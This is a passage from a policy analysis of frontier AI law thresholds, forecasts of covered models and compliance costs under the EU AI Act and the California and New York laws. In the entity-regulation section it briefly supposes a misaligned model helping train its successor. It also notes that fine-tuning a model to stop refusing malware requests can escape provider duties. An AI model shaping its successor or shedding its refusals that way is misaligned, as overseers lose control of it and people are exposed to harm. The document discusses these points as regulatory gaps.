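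The cost to the country is much less certain. Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate, but at 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The main estimate is higher because firms that stay small hire fewer people, and if wages can't adjust, some workers end up unemployed. An earlier version of the study gave a wider range, from under 1% of GDP to over 5%. Some firms may also have reported 49 employees while employing a few more, in which case the bulge would overstate how much growth they gave up.

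In the same early version, workers lose the most, large firms lose something, and small firms are the main winners. Small firms escape the duties and can pay lower wages because larger firms want fewer workers. This is the opposite of the claim that regulation protects big companies. The French limit may well make the economy less productive, but it would do so by discouraging firms from growing rather than by keeping small firms out.

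A frontier AI law would probably cause less of this. The French duties act like a tax that grows with every worker, so a firm with 60 employees pays more than one with 51. The cost of publishing a safety framework hardly rises with a developer's size, so a developer that has crossed the threshold has little reason to limit its growth.

### Where one training run costs more than a start-up

In Janßen and colleagues' account of market entry, which also works for AI, a developer launches a product if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost of development. A new rule raises that cost, so the products that were only just worth making disappear.

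If an app costs $20,000 to develop and a rule adds $10,000, developers won't build any app they expected to earn between $20,000 and $30,000, and there may be thousands of these. If compliance adds $5 million to the $185 million training run described earlier, investors would drop only the models they expected to earn between $185 million and $190 million. Few investors would decide on that difference, because forecasts of what a new model will earn are far too rough.

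Even where the GDPR estimates are sound, they should not be applied to frontier developers. They are a much better fit for companies that adapt someone else's model, because a team that spends $20,000 customising an open-weight model is in nearly the same position as an app developer. The frontier laws mostly do not apply to such a team, but a ten-person company that sells software for screening job applicants will have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. Anyone worried about small firms has more reason to study those duties than the ones for the most capable models.

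Besides creating paperwork, the GDPR restricted what developers could do with users' data. In the German survey, 38% of the developers who relied on advertising said these restrictions had reduced their revenue. An approval rule for AI models is closer to the GDPR in this respect than a disclosure rule is, because a developer earns nothing from a model while waiting for a decision. Under a disclosure rule, the developer can still sell the same model to the same customers.

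Two of the GDPR findings could still apply to AI companies below a threshold. One is that customers become cautious. If they prefer developers with a published safety framework, a start-up may have to write one despite its exemption. The evidence from websites suggests that this caution can fade within months where enforcement is light, but lasts longer where officials are watching.

The other is investor uncertainty. Investors in a would-be frontier developer expect it to cross the threshold one day, so an exemption that covers only the early years is worth less to them than it seems. Clear duties above the threshold matter more. A foreign fund can plan for a known cost of $5 million a year, but it may stay away if it can't tell what a regulator will demand.

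A compute threshold exempts small models more reliably than small firms, because it is based on the computation used in a single project and not, like the French limit, on the number of employees. A company with 40 employees and rich investors can train a model above 10^26 operations, and New York would then require it to publish a report on the model, however small its revenue.

This will be difficult to check with the methods used in France. Garicano and colleagues could see a bulge at 49 employees because France has many firms of about that size. Only a few companies in the world are likely to be near a frontier threshold at any time. If one of them stops growing at $490 million in revenue, it would be hard to tell whether it is avoiding the law or can't find more customers.

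## Which models and companies the thresholds cover

The compute thresholds in frontier AI laws range from 10^23 to 10^26 floating-point operations. At the chip prices and efficiency assumed earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $185,000, 10^25 about $18.5 million and 10^26 about $185 million. A small start-up could afford to cross the lowest threshold, but crossing the highest takes a great deal of money.

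### The tests in each law

The European figures below come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and most of the American figures come from CSIS.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
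| AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | The above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of compute | None | Safety protocol, audits, ability to shut the model down |
| SB 53 and RAISE, frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | Basic report on each model, incident reports |
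| SB 53 and RAISE, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | The above, plus a safety framework and summaries of risk tests |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668 (not passed) | Over $5 million of compute | Over $100 million of compute on models in 12 months | Safety protocol, outside audits |

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 operations of training compute, is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The Commission thought it impossible to list every ability that would qualify a model, so it chose a figure that companies can calculate. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, and 10^23 operations is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. A model above the threshold is still excluded if it does only one kind of task, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller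 model is included if it can competently do many different things. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not mean to cover.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the heavier duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small, dangerous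 models, although someone has to identify such a model before the Commission can designate it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The heavier duties in SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A company with less revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer and has lighter duties. CSIS omits these smaller companies when it describes both laws as covering only developers that meet the revenue threshold.

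Michigan's bill has no compute threshold. CSIS thinks lawmakers had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, a model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train. The bill's second condition, spending of $100 million over 12 months, could count the hundreds of experiments behind a cheap final run. That is an advantage over the other tests, since final runs are a small part of what developers spend on research.

### Why the counts disagree

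*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported two public models trained with more than 10^26 operations in April 2025 and about 30 above 10^25. Thirteen months later, CSIS found three above 10^26 and around 15 more above 10^25. Both relied on Epoch AI's estimates. CSIS's total of about 18 should be higher than the earlier count, because developers kept releasing large models and the compute used to train the older ones does not change.

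The counts differ partly because CSIS counted only notable models currently on the market, which leaves out any that developers have withdrawn. They probably also differ because leading developers no longer disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI cannot place a model above a threshold without enough information to estimate its compute.

CSIS lists three models above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and concluded that California's law would in practice cover only those two companies. The list probably leaves out at least one model from Google or Anthropic. A tenth of the chips that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would reach 10^26 operations in about 32 days. All five companies in Epoch AI's estimates have probably passed that threshold.

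The AI Act can still work even if outsiders struggle to count the models it covers, because developers know roughly how much compute they have used and the Act requires them to tell the Commission. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, though it can withhold trade secrets. That list would show which models the Act covers much more reliably than estimates from public information.

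The EU's basic duties apply to many more companies than its duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing models with systemic risk at "a handful". More than 30 providers in the basic tier had still not published a summary of their training data in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and others had, so the tier must contain well over 30. Small developers covered by the AI Act's model rules are most likely to be in this tier, where the duties are fairly light.

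### A forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They started with the total computing used for AI worldwide. An earlier forecast had this growing 3.4-fold a year, while their own data on past models suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the first figure three times as much weight as the second, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of AI computing would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

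Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, about 90% of it typically went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest, and most of the rest to models between a tenth and a hundredth of that size. They assumed that this pattern would continue. Their computer simulation drew models at random until it had used up the compute for each size range, and they ran it 1,000 times.

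| End of year | Models above 10^25, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how large the biggest run will be. Kumar and Manning assume it could use anywhere from 5% to 50% of a year's training compute. Suppose developers use 10^27 operations in a year. If the largest run takes half, it uses 5 × 10^26 operations, which leaves enough compute for only one more run of that size. If it takes 5%, it uses 5 × 10^25, and the year's compute is enough for 20 such runs, all above 10^25 but none above 10^26.

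Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% range, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test. CSIS's count of three models above 10^26 is far below the forecast for the end of 2026, but this doesn't refute the forecast because so many figures are undisclosed. The forecast's assumption about how developers divide their computing is a better reason for doubt, since Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI suggests that final training runs take a much smaller share than the forecast assumes. If companies keep moving computing power into experiments and serving customers, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expected.

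These are also counts of models, so they could rise while the number of companies hardly grows. The median forecast adds 32 models above 10^25 in 2026. Five or six developers could account for all of them if each launched a headline model every two months. The legal count could be lower still because, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission treats a model that its original developer trains further as the same model. Several product launches may therefore count as one model.

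Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. That would suit an agency with a fixed number of staff. But whether the rule covered a developer could depend on what its competitors trained. For example, a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be covered while the largest model had used 10^27. Once someone had trained a model with 5 × 10^27, another new model the same size as the first would not be covered, even though it would be just as dangerous.

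### How a fixed line ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, while the largest training run grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020. The table starts in a year when the largest run is exactly at the EU's threshold of 10^25. Its last column follows a smaller developer that always uses a hundredth of the leader's compute.

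| Years later | Compute needed to match the first model | Leader's largest run | Smaller developer's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

After three years, any developer can match the first model with about 4 × 10^23 operations. At the prices above, that would cost less than $700,000, down from $18.5 million, even if chip prices had not fallen. The developer would have only the basic EU duties unless the Commission designated the model.

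Meanwhile, the smaller developer's model has crossed the 10^25 threshold, which was meant for the most capable models but now covers this ordinary one. The developer is as far behind the leader as ever, but it now has the same heavy duties. Its run costs about $23 million, while the leader's costs about $2.3 billion.

Which of these problems matters more depends on what a model at the threshold can do. If the original model was harmless, cheap copies are too, and the main harm of an outdated threshold is unnecessary work for smaller developers. If the original could already help someone attack a power grid, the cheap copies are the larger problem, and raising the threshold would make it worse. Few people thought the models of 2023 were that dangerous, so the burden on smaller developers is currently the stronger objection to the EU's threshold. That may not be true of the 10^26 threshold.

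A threshold in dollars exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. Legislators added the $100 million condition to SB 1047 because critics expected falling prices to bring ordinary models under the bill. At $2 per chip-hour, the condition makes no difference because 10^26 operations cost $185 million. If computing became half as expensive, the same run would cost $92.5 million and be exempt. The condition would have protected newcomers, but it would also have exempted more capable models every year.

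### The revision that hasn't come

A recital of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for officials to adjust the threshold over time and add capability benchmarks. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, the quick procedure that Emborg recommended, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), assembled a group of specialists between September 2024 and June 2025, and one of their six reports dealt with compute thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is much more worried about dangerous models than about regulatory burden, also supported revising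 the threshold.

In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, still lists the threshold as 10^25.

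That was 31 months after negotiators agreed on the Act. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have grown more than sixtyfold in that time. The critics have a strong case here. The problem was foreseeable and the Commission already had the power to act, so a slow legislature cannot explain the delay.

Because of this lag, the law covers too many models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold to 10^26 would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. The Commission might reasonably hesitate to raise it without better criteria for designating smaller models, but that makes its decision to postpone work on those criteria harder to understand.

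### Computation after the main run

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do, a weakness that raising the threshold would not fix. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It was trained to reason through a problem before answering, and it did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models in those subjects. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Dean Ball is the former Trump adviser who criticised the withdrawal of Fable 5, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

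Some of the improvement came from heavier post-training. Post-training once took about 1% of developers' training compute, but by mid-2025 observers estimated its share at 10% to 20%. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which can include post-training. Whether a model near a threshold is covered now depends on what counts as training. If post-training counts, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the main run stays under 10^26 when post-training is 5% of the total, but goes over it when post-training is 15%.

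Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions. Should a developer count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training? If a model discovers a more efficient design, should some of the compute behind it count towards the next model? They accept that officials can answer these questions, but expect states to answer them differently. The Commission's guidelines include an annex on estimating compute from either the hardware used or the model's design. The annex is helpful, but it will need revising as methods change.

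No rule for counting training compute can capture the gains from computation done after training. A reasoning model does better when it has more time to work on an answer, and a company can set dozens of small models to work on different parts of a task. A customer with a large budget may therefore get more dangerous results from a model below the threshold than another customer gets from a model above it.

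Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no model property that is a better proxy than compute. A law could refer directly to dangerous abilities, but nobody agrees on how to measure some of them, and developers would have a reason not to look for them. Compute is still useful for deciding which models officials should examine first, though much less so for deciding which ones they can safely ignore.

### Open-weight and modified models

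The AI Act exempts providers of some open-weight models from part of its rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

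This exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic risk, for the good safety reason that nobody can recall published weights. But a non-profit that gives its models away then takes on the same duties as Google after a training run of just over 10^25 operations. If compliance cost the $5 million a year assumed earlier, that would be 27% of the run's $18.5 million cost, a far larger share than at 10^26, and the non-profit would have no sales to recover the money from. This test is the most likely of those in the table to keep out a serious developer.

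The thresholds in the American state laws set duties by compute and revenue, whether or not a company publishes its model's weights. A developer that trains a very large open-weight model and earns little from it would have only the lighter duties in California and New York.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company may not know the original figure. In that case, it uses a fixed threshold instead, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^23 for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk.

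At $2 per chip-hour, those substitutes equal about $62,000 and $6.2 million of computing. A team that spends $20,000 customising an open-weight model stays below both. A team that goes over the limit generally has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to as well, and the team takes on all the heavier duties.

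This rule protects small companies well, but compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Teaching a model to write legal letters in Finnish may take more compute than training it to stop refusing requests for malware. A company that did only the malware training would have no obligations as a provider, and the model's original developer may have no practical way to stop it.

### Regulating the company instead

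Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should cover companies rather than particular models. Their sample text uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion. It applies to anyone who spent more than that on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They borrow the idea from banking and insurance, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the whole firm. A bank's products can become riskier overnight if its internal controls fail, whereas a drug that has already shipped does not become more dangerous because its maker changed something at head office. They think frontier AI is closer to the bank. For example, a developer might fail to protect a secret training method or let a misaligned model help train its successor, and a rule about individual models could easily miss both.

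A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and on how it tested for them. It would also report big decisions in between. Nobody would need to decide whether an update had created a new model, which would remove the problem Kwon and Casper found with gradual changes. Models that a company used only internally would be included from the start. It wouldn't matter that o1-mini was below the compute line, because OpenAI itself would be covered.

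Companies might try to evade a threshold by splitting their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few frontier developers. This seems right for companies with a common owner. It is less clear how the law should treat a start-up whose cloud supplier pays for much of its research in exchange for shares.

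The sample definition could also be hard to apply. It covers work on models whose reasoning is at least comparable to human thinking, or could foreseeably become so. A large company that spends $1 billion on language models, recommendation software and robots would have to decide how much of that spending counts. The answer could be as open to dispute as measurements of training compute, though only a few large companies would be close enough to the threshold for it to matter.

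Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise a more serious objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. If a model that costs $700,000 to train could help someone make a biological weapon, a law for companies that spend $1 billion would do nothing about it. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal freedom and might not work without international agreement, so they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the biggest developers would need their own rules even then, because new dangers would probably appear at those companies first.

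SB 53 and RAISE already partly follow this approach by using a company's revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. But a revenue threshold covers different companies than a research spending threshold, as four invented examples show.

| Company | AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, spends $1.5 billion a year on research, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations | All duties | Lighter duties | Covered |
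| $50 million in sales, spends $300 million, trains a model with 3 × 10^25 | All duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| $10 billion in sales, spends $50 million, trains a general-purpose model with 10^24 | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| $2 million in sales, spends $20,000 adapting an open-weight model | No provider duties | Not covered | Not covered |

The first company best shows why thresholds should count spending. It may be building one of the most capable models in the world, yet California and New York would not require it to have a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The second company has heavy duties only in Europe, and would no longer have them if the Commission raised its compute threshold to 10^26 operations.

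## What compliance costs AI developers

A company above one of these thresholds has to pay to meet the duties attached to it. Critics of AI regulation often quote large compliance costs, but most published figures are for other rules, many of which also apply to small firms.

| Figure | Rule it concerns | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of a system's value | AI Act, 2021 draft, high-risk uses | Any provider of a high-risk system |
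| Up to €400,000 | The same | The same, but the figure assumes a firm of 100 people |
| $344,000 per project | Permission to run self-driving vehicles in China, Europe and Japan | One start-up |
| $22,000–33,000 in the first year | California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses under the state's privacy law |
| 333 hours a year | A US reporting rule, proposed in 2024 but never in force | At most 15 companies |
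| €0.8–1.4 million per model | Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act's model duties | Developers of general-purpose models |

### Where the 17% comes from

Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies to estimate its cost. The resulting *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000 and lists the work needed to meet five requirements, such as keeping records and providing human oversight. This work would take 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, data and security tests would add €18,300, for a total of €29,277, or 17% of the system's value.

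Experts at the project's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the share from 17% to 24%. But the 17% figure assumes that a company does none of this work already, which is unlikely for tasks such as checking a system's accuracy.

Certification costs extra. A provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for developing and checking its products. The researchers took their cost figures for the quality management system mainly from one expert on medical software at Philips, and six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic. A firm with 100 employees and no such system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 in the first year. Under the researchers' formula, which treats about half of most set-up costs as fixed, a ten-person firm would pay €177,000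 to €252,000, more than six times as much per employee.

The high-risk rules therefore have the fixed-cost problem described earlier. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) that small firms would bear similar costs to large ones. It chose to offer small firms help, such as supervised test schemes, rather than an exemption, because a small software company can affect millions of people.

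*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) soon made headlines with a much larger figure of €31 billion over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that he had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI.

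The arithmetic supports CEPS. The study's high forecast of European AI investment for 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion, and 17.22% of that is €31.3 billion. But the researchers assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. They also subtracted the cost of work that companies did anyway and added the cost of certification. Their five-year total was about €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's figure.

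The 10% figure is a guess, and the MEP Axel Voss challenged it in his *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) because the draft defined high-risk systems so broadly. If the true share were 20%, the €4.4 billion would roughly double but still be far below €31 billion.

CEPS was less convincing about small firms. Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave a cost of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system, which is the top of the study's range for a 100-person firm. The European Commission estimated only €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Commission staff had left quality management out of the official assessment because they thought most AI companies already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define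 When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). For a start-up without one, Mueller's figure is probably closer.

To reduce the burden, the Commission proposed in November 2025 letting somewhat larger firms use the simpler documentation allowed for small ones (Eunews, 2025). It expected this and other simplifications to save at least €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) argues that the Commission's savings estimates are too simple and one-sided.

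None of these figures is about frontier models, for which the 2021 draft had no rules. A €31 billion figure appeared again in March 2026, in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Bonefeld-Dahl runs a technology trade association, and her article was about makers of machines and medical devices.

### A start-up's bill and California's privacy rules

In January 2026, an opinion article in Fortune argued that Congress should replace the states' AI laws with national rules. Its main example was PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle company that had recently closed. According to the article, PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulation but paid $344,000 per project.

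*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, the Kennedy School Review article that the figures come from, draws on its authors' experience with the company. It describes three projects in detail, none of them in the United States. China had no official testing standard, so the company spent $25,000 a month on simulations to win approval. A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risks, which took 400 days of staff time instead of 20 and cost $200,000 instead of the $10,000 budgeted for the project. In Japan, the company spent two years and $500,000, partly on publicity to gain officials' trust.

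These costs are high for a small firm and resemble those of the medical device makers that had to apply before the FDA published its criteria. They are a poor guide to what a disclosure law costs a company that trains language models.

The Fortune article also warns that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs can turn a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. This result comes from a simulation that assumed a heavy compliance burden from the start. Tripling a cost removes 20 points of margin only if the cost was already 10% of revenue.

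California's official estimates are more careful, but they concern privacy rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes them in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). The rules require businesses to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, such as on loans or jobs, and to let them opt out. Economists working for the state assumed that compliance would take a business 240 to 360 hours of programming in the first year, at $91.14 an hour, and 15% to 30% as much in later years. They based the hours on their own judgement and on what industry experts told them about related rules.

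For the whole state, this came to $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year after that. Rinehart values ten years of these costs at $18 billion to $28 billion, which looks like an arithmetic error. One year at $835 million and nine at $250 million add up to less than $3.1 billion, even before discounting.

### Five thousand hours divided by fifteen

Rinehart also examined a rule, proposed by the Commerce Department in September 2024, that would require quarterly reports from frontier developers. The department estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided that total by 15 to get the often-quoted figure of 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that even the total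 was much too low.

As a check, Rinehart asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year. ChatGPT's estimate was 280, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. For California's automated-decision rules, ChatGPT's estimate was 80 to 300 hours, and the other two were between 450 and 730. He concluded that officials tend to underestimate the work.

The test is weak evidence for that. On the Commerce rule, one of the three answers was below the official figure and another was close to it. Nobody compared the answers with the records of a company that had done such work, and their fourfold spread suggests that they were largely guesses. Rinehart himself calls all these estimates "heroic". He also cites a GAO review, which found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million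 hours.

The disagreement hardly matters for frontier developers. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists assumed for lawyers, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000. The highest estimate Rinehart quotes is $815,500 a year, from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. That amount would be 0.16% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $500 million.

### The best estimate for large models

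The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the most useful estimate for frontier rules because it covers the work of evaluating a large model. It estimates the cost of the duties that Parliament wanted in June 2023, which The Future Society considered the strictest version under negotiation. The non-profit supported strict rules, so it had a reason to want the cost to look low, but several of its assumptions make the estimate higher.

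For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries, costing €362,500. Larger models would take longer, raising this cost to as much as €644,000 at 10^26 operations. Outside evaluation would cost between €101,000 and €410,000, and documentation and quality management would cost a flat €360,000.

The table adds these up and compares them with two measures of what the model costs. One is The Future Society's estimate of the total investment, which includes buying the chips and a year of salaries. The other is the price of renting chips for the final training run at $2 per chip-hour, the rate used in the earlier examples. The conversion rate is $1.08 per euro.

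| Training compute | Compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of rented training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.8 million | 1.34% | 48% |
| 10^25 | €1.0 million | 0.42% | 5.7% |
| 10^26 | €1.4 million | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The true figure is probably between the last two columns. A developer can reuse the chips it buys for many later models, so charging their full price to one model understates the relative cost of compliance. The rental price overstates it by leaving out staff and experiments. At 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, compliance costs under 1% by either measure. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the cost could matter to a developer with little money. The 48% figure is mostly hypothetical, because the final AI Act doesn't require evaluations for an ordinary model of the size that figure covers.

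The Future Society based its €360,000 estimate on the Commission's figures for high-risk systems, so even this estimate relies partly on costs calculated for a different kind of rule. It also leaves out the cost of protecting a model's weights from theft, which the final Act requires for the most capable models. Good security might cost much more than the evaluations, though a company with a valuable model would pay for much of it even without the Act.

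The cost of compliance also depends on how many models a company releases. For six models of the largest size, it would be about $9 million a year, or 1.8% of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 are more than 5,000 times that $9 million. A company near the threshold would probably release fewer models, and the $5 million a year assumed earlier would cover three of the largest size.

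### State laws and audits

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's Code of Practice costs a developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state. SB 53 probably adds little cost for developers, since it mostly requires what they already do. Even if compliance cost as much as The Future Society's highest estimate, a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.3% of its revenue on compliance for one model a year.

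No one appears to have estimated the cost of the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The Commission's 2021 study estimated that an outside audit of a 100-person firm's quality management system would cost €32,550 to €65,100 at first and about €9,000 annually after that. Auditing a frontier developer would cost more, since the auditor has to understand the models and the company's safety framework. But even a $2 million audit would be only 0.4% of $500 million in revenue.

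Finding an auditor may be harder than paying one. When legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, they delayed it until 2030 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Illinois set its start for 2028. If there are only a few qualified auditors by then, the largest developers can book them early and outbid a newcomer.

Regulators' fees could exceed a developer's own compliance costs. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected that a proposed state commission overseeing some frontier companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly from fees, assessments and penalties. If five companies split $30 million a year equally, each would pay $6 million. That would be 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A fee in proportion to revenue would be fairer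 to the smaller company.

### How costs reach exempt firms

A small firm exempt from a frontier law can still pay for it through its suppliers and customers. The most obvious way is through higher prices, but the increases are tiny. If a developer with $5 billion in revenue passed on $9 million of compliance costs, its prices would rise by 0.18%. A start-up that spends $100,000 a year on the developer's models would pay $180 more.

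Contracts could add to a start-up's compliance costs. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, expects SB 53 to affect employers that buy AI, through contract clauses that pass duties from one company to the next. A start-up that buys AI from a frontier developer and sells to a bank might have to promise the bank that it will report incidents, then pay a lawyer to check whether the developer has made the start-up the same promise. Nobody has measured how common such clauses are.

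Companies told Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) that clients were turning to large providers because they assumed these were more likely to comply. A forklift manufacturer, for example, trusted Adobe and Microsoft but saw major shortcomings among smaller software vendors. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, their commissioned white paper, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the results show that some clients favor large providers for this reason, but not how many. They also found that most companies struggled more with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act itself.

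Small firms may also have to compete for outside help. Interviewees complained that the bodies that certify high-risk products lacked capacity. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the European standards organisations were planning about 35 technical standards for the AI Act, and a company may need six to 12 months to implement one. A start-up with a single compliance officer can't work on many at once.

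Losing access to a model could cost a small firm far more than any of these compliance costs. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days, a company with $20 million in annual revenue would have lost about $1 million in sales if its only product relied on the model and it could not switch to another. Disclosure laws create much less risk of losing access.

Rules for large developers can also reduce a small firm's costs. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model needs to know how the developer trained it. One small legal software company told Hacker and colleagues that it had no real insight into how open-weight models were trained, which made compliance extremely difficult. The AI Act's documentation exemption for open-weight models saves their developers money but leaves each business user with more work.

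### Waiting until AI can do the work

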